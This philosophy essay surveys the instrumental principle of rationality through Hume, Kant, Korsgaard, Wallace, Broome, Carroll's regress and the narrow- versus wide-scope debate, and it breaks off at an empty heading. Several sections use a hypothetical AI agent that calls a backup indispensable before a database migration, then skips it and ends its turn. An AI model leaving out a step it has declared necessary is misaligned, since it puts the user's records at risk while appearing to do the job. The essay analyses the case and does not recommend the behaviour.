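# The instrumental principle of rationality applied to artificial agents

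## The principle and what counts as breaking it

The instrumental principle is a proposed rule of rationality that whoever intends an end must also intend the means they believe necessary to it. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around other smokers, and irrational to do nothing to quit.

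Most philosophers who write about the instrumental principle agree that something has gone wrong with someone who intends to quit smoking but does nothing about it. They disagree about the exact form of the principle, whether anyone has a reason to obey it, and whether anyone can knowingly break it. Software agents have added a new kind of case to the dispute. These programs, today mostly built on large language models (systems trained to produce text), receive a goal, write out a plan and carry out the steps by operating other software. Such a program can write that a step is indispensable and then leave it out. Whether it has broken the principle depends on what counts as breaking it. Even for people, fewer failures count than it might seem, because people often fail to take the means to their ends without being irrational.

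### Ends are things intended

An older tradition took a person's ends to be whatever the person desires. More recent work starts from intention, and Way explains why with an example. Someone wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film that is playing for the last time. They can't do both, so they will fail to take the means to one of them. That isn't irrational, because there is nothing wrong with having conflicting desires. But they do seem irrational if they *intend* to work on the paper and take no means to doing so, or if they intend both to work and to see the film.

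Intending to do something involves a commitment that wanting to do it does not. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), "Intention is not merely predominant desire." A person can want something more than anything else and still be deciding whether to pursue it, whereas someone who intends to pursue it has settled that question, at least for now. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that ordinary people distinguish desires from intentions in much this way, by the type of content, the degree of commitment and the function each attitude has in reasoning. On their account, a person weighs desires against one another at the start of deliberation and forms an intention at the end, as the last step before action.

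Rating something highly is also different from intending to do it. A person may rank a month in Rome above every other holiday they can think of, and would pick it if offered the choice, without having any plan to go. Because the ranking doesn't commit them to going, they are not incoherent if they don't look up trains.

An agent can also intend an end before doing anything to pursue it. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), starts the theory from intentional action, the actual pursuit of an end. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, objects that an agent can be irrational before that pursuit begins. Suppose someone decides to swim in a race tomorrow, believes that they must intend to register online to do so, and does not intend to register. They already seem irrational, although they have not packed a bag or looked up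 directions. Tenenbaum could reply that many actions have gaps in them (someone baking a cake stops to check on the cat), and that the swimmer's action simply begins with a gap. Brunero answers that if the swimmer never takes any step, there is no surrounding action for the gap to be part of. His objection seems right, and it matters here because the cases that cause the most trouble are those in which an agent announces an end and then does nothing.

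### Which missing means count

The instrumental principle concerns means that the agent believes *necessary*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) shows why with the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get them there, but does not intend to fly. They need not be making a mistake, since they may think it cheaper to go by sea and intend that instead. Some philosophers find this focus on necessary means too narrow. There surely are rational standards for choosing among several adequate means, but they are hard to state. Even "take the best means" has exceptions. Way notes that flying may be the best way from London to Paris, but a slower route may still be the rational choice for someone who could visit friends along it.

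The principle applies only when an agent believes that her end will not come about unless she intends the means. Believing that something is necessary for the end is not enough. For example, a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she expects to get the tooth out whether or not she intends it to hurt. But she also believes that she will remove the tooth only if she intends to use her instruments, so she would be irrational if she did not intend to use them. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, draws the same contrast with a teacher who intends to grade fairly. The teacher expects fair grades to hurt some students' feelings but need not intend the hurt. If the teacher thinks that fair grading depends on intending to hide the names on the papers, the principle applies.

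Pain and hurt feelings are side effects. The qualification also covers genuine preconditions that will be met for some other reason. *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome, 2005) gives an example. The Queen intends to catch a plane at ten in the morning, which requires her to be awake at six. She believes she will be awake then anyway, because she intends to get up at five to feed the corgis. She can be entirely rational without intending to be awake at six.

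Incoherence also requires believing that the missing intention is necessary *now*. A student starting a doctorate intends to earn the degree and believes that, once the dissertation is done, she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She has no such intention today, but that seems harmless because she may trust herself to form it when the time comes. Brunero adds details to his race example to rule out such explanations. The swimmer has long held both the intention and the belief, so he cannot claim that he needs time to adjust to them. Other people have pointed both out to him. Online registration is also about to close, so he cannot leave the matter for later. Few real situations are this constrained, and Joseph Raz concluded that opportunities for this sort of incoherence may be very rare.

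With these conditions in place the pattern can be written out. Let E be the end and M the means. An agent is means-end incoherent at a time *t* when, at *t*, the agent

- intends to E,
- believes that it will E only if it intends, at *t*, to M, and
- does not intend to M.

Some authors replace the last line with "refuses to intend to M", which makes the pattern even rarer. All three conditions must hold at the same time. Someone who intends in March to emigrate, gives up the idea in April and learns in May that the visa deadline is that week is never incoherent. The definition leaves open whether the agent's fault lies in the missing intention (the narrow-scope reading) or only in the combination of the three conditions (the wide-scope reading).

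### Belief without certainty

People are not certain of everything they believe, which causes a problem for the second condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone believes that they will arrive on time only if they steal a neighbour's car, which they are unwilling to do. They also think there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. The encyclopedia cites Nuñez, who argued in 2020 that someone in this kind of situation may rationally intend to arrive on time. The thought is that planning on a belief means betting on it, and a sensible person does not bet on every belief at any stakes. Someone who will not steal but badly needs to be on time has good reason to keep the bicycle as an option.

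One reply is that the cyclist has only the goal of arriving on time and does not strictly intend to. This saves the definition by narrowing what counts as an intention, but mere goals seem to fall under the principle as well. Brunero, arguing about a different question, describes a man who sets out to lift a heavy log off his porch without believing that he will manage it. Perhaps he too has only a goal. But if he believes that he will lift the log only if he intends to bend his knees, and he does not intend to bend them, he still looks incoherent. So calling the cyclist's attitude a goal does not obviously exempt the cyclist from the principle. It seems better to restrict the belief instead. The pattern is a failing in agents who treat it as settled, for the purpose of deciding what to do, that the end depends on intending the means, and the cyclist does not treat this as settled.

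### Must the agent believe that its intentions make a difference?

The dentist and Queen cases led to a definition of instrumental irrationality on which the agent believes it will do the necessary thing only if it intends to. Most recent writers follow Broome in accepting this definition. Jian (2025), in *Practical Rationality and the Belief in the Efficacy of Intention*, asks whether they should. Broome's argument begins with a simpler pattern, in which someone intends to E, believes that doing M is necessary for E, and does not intend to M. This can be rational, because the person may expect to do M anyway. Broome infers that instrumental irrationality must also include the belief that one will do M only if one intends to.

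Jian tests the inference on a related kind of irrationality, intending two things one believes are incompatible. This too looks rational in some cases. In a well-known example of Michael Bratman's, a player aims at targets in two video games at once, knowing that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. Success at either is uncertain, and aiming at both gives the player the best chance of hitting one. (Whether the player *intends* to hit each target is disputed.) If Broome's reasoning were sound, the same steps would show that inconsistent intentions are irrational only in someone who believes they will do whatever they intend. Jian rejects that conclusion and attributes it to a conception of rationality on which people respond to the expected effects of having an intention. Jian thinks they should respond instead to relations between actions, namely which ones exclude each other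 and which ones are indispensable to others.

The parallel is a good reason to doubt that Broome's inference is valid in general. But the Queen is still not irrational, so anyone who drops the efficacy condition must explain in some other way why she may rely on the corgis to wake her. The definition above keeps the condition, as does most of the literature.

### Fitting together and having reason

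A person can be means-end coherent even if his end is not worth pursuing. Consider a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. He intends to do it, and he knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient. His attitudes are coherent if he intends to press the button, and means-end incoherent if he keeps his end and his belief but does not intend to press it. Whether he *ought* to press it, or has any reason to, is a separate question. Philosophers who derive reasons from what a person most desires have to say that he ought to. Those who derive reasons from what is of independent value can say that he ought not to, and still agree that pressing the button is the coherent thing for him to intend.

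The two questions can have different answers because of facts as well as values. Suppose someone intends to drink a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of them contains gin, but it contains petrol. Mixing the contents with tonic would be coherent, but on any view that ties reasons to the actual circumstances, they have no reason to do it.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, call the fitting together of attitudes structural rationality, and contrast it with substantive rationality, which is responding to reasons. They point out that to judge whether it is sensible for someone to aim at medical school, we have to know what information that person has about their chances, the costs and whether they would enjoy being a doctor. But we can tell that someone is incoherent just from knowing that they intend to go, believe that they must take the entrance exam, and do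 not intend to take it.

### The missing backup

People usually make their intentions plain enough that this requirement is easy to overlook, but it is harder to overlook in the following case. A software agent has the job of migrating a company's records from an old database to a new one. It writes that it will complete the migration tonight, and that it can do so only if it now decides to make a backup of the records. It has a command for making backups, and nothing prevents the agent from using it. But it makes no backup and ends its turn, meaning that it stops producing text and commands and returns control to the user.

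Taken at face value, the agent's two statements match the definition. The agent says that the backup is necessary, that deciding to make it is also necessary, and that the time to decide is now. Because it mentions the decision as well as the backup, the case fits the pattern however one answers Jian's question. But the definition is about attitudes, and the session record contains only text and commands.

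The agent may have dropped the end between writing the first statement and ending its turn, in which case there may have been no moment when it held both the end and the belief but lacked the intention. Or it may never have had the end. The first statement may have been only what is usually written at the start of such a job, or the agent may have valued a finished migration highly without having decided to produce one. Alternatively, the agent may have lacked the belief. It could have copied the second statement from the operating instructions while believing that a scheduled backup would run during the night anyway, which would put it in the same position as the Queen.

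If the agent had both the end and the belief, it may have failed to connect them, which the definition counts as incoherence. Some philosophers would want to excuse this failure. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report the view that inconsistent beliefs are irrational only in someone who recognises the inconsistency, and one could say the same about an end and a neglected means. Or the agent may have no intentions or beliefs of the relevant kind, in which case the principle doesn't apply to it.

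## Hume, Kant and Korsgaard on why ends commit us to means

The definition of means-end incoherence identifies a combination of attitudes but doesn't explain what is wrong with having it. On one reading of David Hume, having it doesn't make a person unreasonable. Much of the later debate is an attempt to explain why this view can't be right.

### Hume and the burning hotel

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. Many readers have taken him to mean that reason can judge the means people choose but not their ends. In the same passage he seems to treat choosing "means insufficient for the end" as unreasonable, but he soon adds that, strictly speaking, the fault lies in a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a driver who intends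 to get to Memphis, wrongly believes that a certain highway goes there, and so intends to stay on it. On Hume's view, only the driver's belief is unreasonable, not the intention.

Hume starts from the idea that reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world as being a certain way. Hume thinks that passions, intentions and actions don't represent anything, so they can't be false. If only what is false can be contrary to reason, they can't be contrary to reason either. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) illustrates the difference between beliefs and intentions with someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. On finding out that they haven't been shopping yet, this person would have to drop a belief that they had, but they keep the intention and go when Wednesday comes. An intention is more like an architect's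 blueprint, which guides what will be built, than a sketch of a finished building.

Taken strictly, this argument implies that no intention, or failure to intend, can be irrational. Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram have concluded that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason as a whole, not a defender of instrumental rationality, as has Korsgaard (2008) in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997. Kieran Setiya has argued against this reading. Millgram's *Practical Nihilism* attributes to Hume the view that nothing could count as an argument that you ought to do something. The sceptical reading also separates Hume from the theory that people most often call Humean, on which a person's reasons come from their strongest desires. A defender of that theory can call it unreasonable to choose your own ruin when you most want something else, but on the sceptical reading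 Hume could do so only if a false belief lay behind the choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia tests Hume's view with John Broome's 1997 example of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire. He intends to live, and he knows that the only way to escape involves intending to go through the open window. But he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames consume him. He has no false beliefs, so on Hume's view there is nothing to criticise, yet he seems clearly instrumentally irrational. Broome writes that anyone with this combination of attitudes is "necessarily irrational". The same failure also has more ordinary causes. Korsgaard pointed out in an earlier paper that rage, depression, distraction or grief can keep people from doing what they know they need to do.

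The driver on the way to Memphis poses the opposite problem for Hume. The driver's intention rests on a false belief, but his attitudes are coherent, and he may have had excellent evidence about the highway. So incoherence and false belief can each occur without the other.

A follower of Hume could accept all this and say that the man in the hotel is behaving disastrously but not unreasonably. That position is consistent, but it doesn't explain what nearly everyone thinks is wrong with him. The other response is to deny that the case is possible, because perhaps a man who sits there singing doesn't really intend to live. One sentence of Kant's seems to make this true by definition.

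### Kant's analytic claim

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do as a means to an end they will, where willing is closer to intending than to wanting. For example, "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance exam" doesn't apply to anyone who has no end that the exam would serve. A categorical imperative, such as "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance", applies to people whatever their ends are.

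Kant thought hypothetical imperatives needed "no special discussion". He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are indispensably necessary to it and in his power (4:417). He called this proposition *analytic*, meaning that it is true because of the concepts it contains, like "all bachelors are unmarried". Korsgaard rightly amends the claim to refer to the means a person *believes* necessary, since someone can fail to will a means they have never heard of without being incoherent.

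If the claim really is analytic, it seems to leave no room for the imperative it is supposed to explain:

1. By definition, whoever wills an end wills the means he believes necessary to it.
2. So anyone who doesn't will the means doesn't will the end.
3. So nobody ever wills an end and fails to will the means. The man on the windowsill did not will to live, whatever he told himself.
4. But an imperative, according to Kant, is a command addressed to a will that is capable of following it and also of not following it.
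5. So there can be no imperative to will the means to one's ends.

Kant clearly thought that there are such imperatives. His sentence also says that a person wills the means "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions", a qualification that the list leaves out. With this qualification, the definition covers only people who are willing rationally. Step 2 no longer follows, because someone who doesn't will the means may still will the end, but without reason having decisive influence on his actions. This could be true of the man in the hotel. In another version of the claim, Kant wrote about what happens if I "fully" will an effect, and perhaps he meant "fully" as the same qualification.

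Most readers therefore take Kant to mean that rationality *requires* whoever wills an end to will the means. They disagree about whether the requirement is narrow or wide in scope. A few philosophers, including Stephen Finlay, defend the conclusion that Kant needs to avoid, which is that nobody can be instrumentally incoherent.

The repair makes failure possible again, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care about failing. The claim that is true by definition now covers only people in whom reason has decisive influence. The man on the windowsill could accept that such people climb out of windows and ask what that has to do with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Korsgaard finds this weakness in the *Groundwork* itself. On her reading, Kant thought we should comply with hypothetical imperatives simply because they express what a perfectly rational agent would do, a position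 she calls "dogmatic rationalist".

Other philosophers have complained that Kant made hypothetical imperatives look easier to explain than they are. An "ought" that depends on someone's ends is still an "ought" and still needs explaining. Hampton and Russ Shafer-Landau have argued that it may be no easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than a moral "ought". If they are right, those who doubt that morality has any authority over us can't assume that the instrumental principle does.

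### Willing as commitment

Korsgaard thinks neither traditional approach can explain the instrumental principle, because rationalists can't explain how it could motivate anyone and empiricists can't explain how it could guide anyone. Her own explanation, which she finds in Kant's mature work, begins with what it is to will something. She writes, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". On her view, this includes a commitment to taking the means.

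Kant's unqualified sentence made willing the means part of willing the end by definition, whereas Korsgaard makes only the *commitment* to the means part of it. People do not always live up to their commitments. Someone who promises to come to dinner is committed to coming, because that is what a promise is, but may still stay at home. Likewise, the man in the hotel can will to live, commit himself by doing so to going through the window, and still not go. He is irrational because he fails to do what he has committed himself to. This also answers his question about what the habits of rational people have to do with him, since the commitment is his own.

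Korsgaard argues that if no ends were required of us, we could not be required to take the means to the ends we happen to have. Millgram describes her strategy as an argument on two fronts against instrumentalists, who accept requirements on means but none on ends. She thinks that any argument they have for requirements on means can be turned into one for requirements on ends. She also thinks that a nihilist, who accepts no practical requirements at all, can turn any argument they have against requirements on ends into one against requirements on means. If she is right, instrumentalists must accept both kinds of requirement or neither. Korsgaard concludes that they should accept both, because she takes it for granted that nobody can live as a nihilist.

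Millgram thinks that nihilism may be an option after all. Part of his case seems to be that people are remarkably bad at finding means that work, and remarkably unconcerned about it. He mentions spine surgeons who kept injecting cement into fractured bones after two careful studies had found the treatment no better than a placebo. This is good evidence that people often choose ineffective means, but it isn't evidence against the instrumental principle. Like the driver on the way to Memphis, a surgeon who wrongly believes that the injections work has coherent attitudes but a false belief.

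### Ends the agent sees no good in

Korsgaard holds that an agent who commits to an end must approve of it, which means taking it to be good in some sense and thinking there is a reason to pursue it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can commit themselves to things without any such approval. In a spiteful mood, someone might resolve to burn all their roommate's books without believing that this is good or justified in any way. The decision is still their own, and they can still fail to carry it out, for example by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen.

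Another of Wallace's characters decides, against their better judgment, to go out and buy a bottle of rum. The first shop is closed and the second is out of stock, but they keep going. People can be very good at finding the one shop in town that sells rum at midnight. Wallace calls this skill in pursuing ends one thinks bad "cleverness", and it seems to be a form of rationality. Someone who is determined to have the rum, knows of only one open shop and won't go to it is failing in the same way as the man in the hotel, even though they would be better off at home.

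Korsgaard had considered a similar character, the "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without supposing that there is anything independently good about it. She argued that even he must think his choice has given him a reason to pursue it. Otherwise he would have nothing to say to himself when he felt distracted or tempted to give up. Wallace answers that the book-burner can tell himself that he has resolved to burn the books. This doesn't justify the burning, but people can carry out a decision without a justification for it.

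He concedes that this is harder over longer periods. Suppose someone believes they ought to spend next Saturday at the office reading admissions files. It would be odd for them to say they intend to stay home and watch the game instead, because they would presumably hope not to act on that intention and could hardly build other plans around it. But short-term cases are familiar. People turn on the television knowing that nothing is on and that they should get back to work.

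Wallace supports these examples by contrasting intention with belief. It is paradoxical to say "it's true, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I really ought to do this, but I'm going to do that instead". To believe something is already to take it to be true, whereas deciding to do something doesn't seem to include judging that it is good.

The examples are convincing, but they count only against Korsgaard's claim that commitment requires approval. Wallace himself keeps the idea that commitment is what brings an agent under the instrumental principle. Kant's own examples support Wallace. A poisoner who doesn't intend the means he believes necessary to kill his victim is incoherent in the same way as a doctor who doesn't intend the means he believes necessary to cure his patient. The principle could therefore apply to the software agent that skipped the backup whether or not it regarded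 the migration as worth doing. The agent would still need to have committed itself to the migration, and writing that it will complete the job tonight may or may not amount to that.

### A will that always fails

Korsgaard also considers a person who never follows the instrumental principle, because timidity, idleness or depression always stops them from taking the means to their ends. She says that this person never really wills an end. The desire to pursue the end and the desires that draw them away from it take turns, and the person's will is never active. There is then no difference between the will and these desires, so the person does not exist as an agent. Korsgaard concludes that this is why we must conform to the principle.

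Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver have objected that this gives nobody a reason to conform on each occasion. At most it gives them a reason not to fail so often that they stop being agents. Take a woman who runs a business competently for twenty years. One spring she intends to renew her passport, knows that she has to decide to send off the form that day, and doesn't decide to. She is incoherent on that occasion, but her status as an agent is in no danger. (The man in the hotel does soon cease to be an agent, but only because of the fire.)

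One could try to save the argument by applying it to each action separately. A claim in Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) might allow this. As the *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* explains it, to act is to constitute yourself as the cause of some end, which requires taking some appropriate means to it. If every action depends on the principle in this way, a single lapse matters, but it is hard to see how the lapse could be an action. If it isn't one, Kant's puzzle returns, because no action could violate the principle. Korsgaard would need to explain how something can fall short of the principle and still be an action.

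Korsgaard's argument seems more successful as an account of when someone has ends at all. If a person keeps announcing ends but never takes any of the means, it eventually becomes implausible that they intend those ends. Likewise, we would have little reason to think a program had ends if it skipped an indispensable step in every job, but it would be harder to deny that it had them if it skipped a single backup after completing hundreds of other jobs.

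### Must it be possible to break a norm?

Kant's puzzle assumes that an agent can't be under a norm unless failure is possible. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, explains why this idea is attractive by comparing norms with laws of nature. If fruit fell faster than a supposed law of gravity allows, the law would be false. But someone who drives on the left along Route 66 doesn't falsify American traffic law. If nothing could count as violating a supposed norm, it is unclear why we should call it a norm rather than a description of what happens.

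Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, examined this assumption and found that it is ambiguous. Fix sets out the three interpretations that Lavin distinguishes:

- On the *strong imperatival* interpretation, an agent is subject to a principle only if she can violate it through a genuinely practical error, and not just because of some defect in her theoretical reasoning.
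- On the *weak imperatival* interpretation, she must be able to violate it, but it doesn't matter why she does.
- On the *logical* interpretation, there only has to be some kind of action that would violate the principle if she did it. She need not be able to do it.

Hume thought that an action can be unreasonable only because of a false belief. Agents who fit this account could satisfy the weak interpretation, since they can still go wrong through their beliefs, but they could never satisfy the strong one. They could not fail in the way the man in the hotel does, because he goes wrong even though all his beliefs are correct.

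Lavin criticizes the strong interpretation, particularly Korsgaard's use of it. She derives our commitment to the instrumental principle from the nature of agency, on the view that being able to act is partly being able to follow the principle. But she also holds that imperatives are addressed to beings who may or may not follow them. If being subject to the principle requires being able to violate it, then being able to act is also partly being able to violate it. Lavin argues that we can then no longer derive a commitment to *follow* the principle from the nature of agency, because violating it belongs to agency just as much. He therefore rejects the strong interpretation and accepts the logical one, which also allows for a perfectly rational agent who is subject to the principle and never fails to act on it.

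Fix agrees that there is a problem but thinks Lavin has misdiagnosed it. In his view, the mistake is to treat the ability to violate a principle as separate from the ability to comply with it. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 has exercised their ordinary ability to add, but has done so badly. If people had separate abilities to comply and to violate, they would face the question of which to use. Any answer would be another instruction that they could comply with or violate, so the question would never be settled. Fix concludes that the possibility of error comes with having an ability.

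This account of the hotel case is plausible, and it helps Korsgaard. If someone can exercise the capacity to act badly without exercising a rival capacity, then agency can still favour following the principle. Lavin's logical interpretation helps less with Kant's puzzle. It allows that a particular agent may be unable to violate the principle, but Fix takes it to require that some possible agent could. If it were true by definition, without qualification, that whoever wills the end wills the means, no possible agent could violate the principle, so on Fix's reading there would still be no norm.

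### Carroll's regress

Suppose someone tells the man on the windowsill that he ought to take the means to his ends. He sincerely adopts this as one of his ends, but goes on singing. It is not obvious what one could say to him next.

Philosophers have compared this problem to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which Achilles and a Tortoise discuss a simple argument. Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other (A), and the two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same (B), so the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B and asks what could force him to accept Z. Achilles offers a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as well, and again asks what could force him to accept Z. Achilles can go on adding premises for ever without getting the Tortoise to accept Z, because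 the Tortoise refuses to apply *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", to any of them.

In the practical version, someone has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it, but doesn't intend the means because they don't apply instrumental rationality to any of their ends. Giving this person the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires wouldn't help, because they wouldn't apply instrumental rationality to that end either.

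In 1997, Peter Railton used this regress to answer a sceptic who asks, "Why should I comply with the norms of practical rationality?" Railton argues that the sceptic is already committed to instrumental rationality, since the question is whether complying would advance the sceptic's ends. And the sceptic can't treat this commitment as one more end to drop at will, because that would lead to the regress. Ralph Wedgwood replied in 2005 that the sceptic needn't think of the commitment as an end. It could instead be a disposition or capacity that the sceptic applies to ends. A capacity avoids the regress, but the sceptic can still ask why they should exercise it, since having an ability doesn't settle whether to use it.

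James Dreier drew a more ambitious conclusion in 2001. We normally give someone a reason to believe Q by getting them to believe P and "if P then Q", but this doesn't work on the Tortoise. In the same way, Dreier argues, we can't give practical reasons to anyone who refuses to draw conclusions about means from their ends. He concludes that people must be instrumentally rational to be receptive to reasons at all, and infers that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this doesn't follow, because what people need in order to respond to reasons is different from what they have reason to do. Troy Jollimore made a related point, that the Tortoise may well have a reason to accept Z, given the premises he accepts or simply given the evidence, even though he refuses to draw the conclusion. This seems right, since the man in the hotel still has a reason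 to climb out of the window even though he doesn't respond to it.

Korsgaard used the regress in 2009 against realists, who hold that there are facts about what we ought to do. Suppose it is a fact that we ought to be instrumentally coherent. A sceptic can ask why they ought to apply this fact to their actions. If the realist replies that it is a further fact that the sceptic ought to apply it, the sceptic can ask the same question about that fact. Realists can reasonably reply that the first fact was already an answer, because a fact about what you ought to do requires you to act in a certain way. Anyone who asks why they should act in accordance with such facts in general hasn't understood what they are.

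So the regress supports the conclusion that an agent can't come to follow the instrumental principle merely by having it as one of its ends. The agent has to be disposed to act on whatever ends it has. The regress doesn't establish the stronger claims that we should follow the principle or that all reasons are instrumental.

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, but their regress argument can be extended to the missing backup. Suppose the agent's developers respond by adding "Take the means to your ends" to its instructions. If the agent adopts this instruction, it gains another end, and making the backup is a means to that end just as it was a means to completing the migration. If the agent wasn't disposed to act on the end it already had, there is no reason to expect it to act on the new one.

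The line could still have an effect. A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, so the extra sentence might lead it to recheck its plan and find that it hasn't made the backup, much as a reminder helps a person. But a reminder works on someone who is already inclined to take the means once they notice it is missing. If the extra sentence alone is enough to make the agent run the backup, the agent was probably already disposed to act on its ends, and the omission had some other cause. The developers could also train the model to carry out the steps it has called necessary. This would be closer to giving it the disposition Wedgwood describes than to giving it another end, so the regress is no objection to it.

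## Narrow-scope and wide-scope versions of the principle

The software agent that skipped its backup could restore coherence by deciding to make the backup, giving up on finishing the migration tonight, or ceasing to believe that the migration depends on the backup. Philosophers disagree about whether all three satisfy the instrumental principle. The answer settles whether someone who has a terrible end is thereby required to pursue it.

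### The two formulations

Let I(E) mean that the agent intends to E, and let B(E only if I(M)) mean that the agent believes it will E only if it intends to M. O(...) means that the agent is required to make what is in the brackets true. All the attitudes belong to the same moment. The two versions are:

- *Narrow scope:* if I(E) and B(E only if I(M)), then O(I(M)).
- *Wide scope:* O(if I(E) and B(E only if I(M)), then I(M)).

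On the narrow reading, anyone who has the end and the belief is required to intend the means. On the wide reading, the requirement covers the whole conditional. Most wide-scopers use "if" here in the logician's sense, in which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. So the agent fails to make this one true only by having the end and the belief without intending the means. The wide version is therefore a ban on that combination, or equivalently a requirement to do at least one of three things:

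O(not I(E), or not B(E only if I(M)), or I(M)).

Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that defenders of the wide reading can state it in either of these ways, without a conditional. The view then doesn't depend on how we interpret English sentences like "if you want to catch the train, you ought to leave now."

An agent violates the narrow-scope version exactly when it violates the wide-scope version, so the man singing in the burning hotel violates both. The two versions differ in what they require of someone who has the end and the belief.

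### The ruler and his rival

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading we can argue as follows:

1. If the ruler has this end and this belief, he is required to intend to kill his rival.
2. He has the end and the belief.
3. So he is required to intend to kill his rival.

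Philosophers call this step *detaching* the requirement from its condition. If the requirement is normative, the ruler now ought to intend a murder, or at least has a reason to, and he has brought this about just by being ambitious. Philosophers call this result *bootstrapping*. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives a more everyday case, in which a student intends to pass a class and believes she must cheat on the exam to do so. She still ought not to cheat.

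On the wide reading the conclusion doesn't follow, because the ruler can also satisfy the requirement by giving up his ambition. To derive the conclusion, we would need a rule saying that if *p* is true, and someone is required to make it true that if *p* then *q*, then they are required to make *q* true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that most philosophers reject this rule. To see why, suppose a restaurant has to ensure that if a dish contains nuts, the menu says so. Today's soup contains nuts, but the restaurant doesn't have to change the menu, since the cook can make the soup without nuts.

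The narrow reading could be weakened so that the end and the belief give the agent only some reason to intend the means. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, considers someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that they must stand in line for it. They could have some reason to stand in line even if they ought to be somewhere else. But people often have some reason to do a thing and rightly don't do it, because they have better reasons against it. The weaker principle therefore doesn't explain why this person has definitely gone wrong if they don't intend to stand in line.

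Another proposal, from Korsgaard and Raz, is that people ought to take the means only to ends they ought to pursue. This blocks the argument about the ruler, but it leaves out too much. Someone may have no obligation to go to either the beach or the mountains, but would still be irrational to decide on the beach and take no steps to get there. Rippon points out in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* that the proposal also leaves no room for what Wallace called cleverness, the skill of pursuing a bad end well.

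Defenders of the narrow reading can also distinguish between senses of "ought". Kieran Setiya describes a man who intends to count the blades of grass in his garden but can't be bothered to record which ones he has counted, so he starts again every morning. Fogal (2018), in *On the Scope, Jurisdiction, and Application of Rationality and the Law*, observes that we want to say both that such a person should keep records, given the project, and that they should not, since the project is pointless. Mark Schroeder accepts the narrow principle for a subjective "ought", the sense in which a person who reasonably mistakes petrol for gin ought to take a sip. Stephen Finlay accepts it for an instrumental "ought", on which the principle means roughly that the end won't come about without the means. Niko Kolodny keeps narrow requirements but denies that they are normative.

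These proposals make the verdict on the ruler less shocking, but they don't remove the difficulty. Way argues in a later paper, *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, that the narrow reading is implausible even as a claim about rationality alone. If someone intends to do something obviously crazy, it would be odd to hold that rationality requires them to intend the means to it. And if they come to their senses and drop the end, they haven't failed to do anything rationality required.

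### From Hill to Schroeder

The wide reading entered the modern debate as an interpretation of Kant. In 1973 Thomas Hill took Kant's principle to be that everyone should "take the necessary means or else give up the end". Patricia Greenspan also distinguished the two readings in 1975. In 1983 Stephen Darwall used the wide reading against the popular theory that all of a person's reasons depend on their desires or ends. Suppose Jo intends to murder Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is irrational, and a defender of the theory could infer that Jo's end provides a strong reason to use the cleaver, which Jo is ignoring. Darwall replied that Jo's irrationality is a failure of coherence, which by itself implies nothing about what Jo has reason to do.

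John Broome's work from 1999 onwards made the wide reading influential, and Wallace defended a version of it in 2001. By 2004 it was familiar enough for Schroeder, in *The scope of instrumental reason*, to present the argument for it as a routine that philosophers repeat in one area after another, including promises, knowledge and moral beliefs. The argument begins with Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at a party affects what each of them ought to do differently. So it seems that if you have an end, you ought to take the means to it. On the narrow reading of this sentence, people with murderous ends ought to take the means to murder, which is unacceptable. Since the sentence is surely true on some reading, the argument goes, the wide one must be right.

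Schroeder thinks the routine is a mistake, and his example suggests why. On the wide reading, Ronnie and Bradley are under the same requirement: to take the means to dancing or not have it as an end. Neither is required to go to the party. The wide reading avoids the bad result for the murderer, but it also doesn't imply that Ronnie's love of dancing gives him anything in particular to do. A wide-scoper can answer that a coherence requirement isn't meant to imply this, and that any reason Ronnie has to go to the party comes from his enjoyment of dancing.

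It isn't always clear which reading a philosopher defends. *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder's reply to Raz, lists Korsgaard's 1997 article among defences of the wide-scope reading, whereas Kiesewetter and Worsnip cite the same article for the narrow-scope one.

### Which reading is Kant's?

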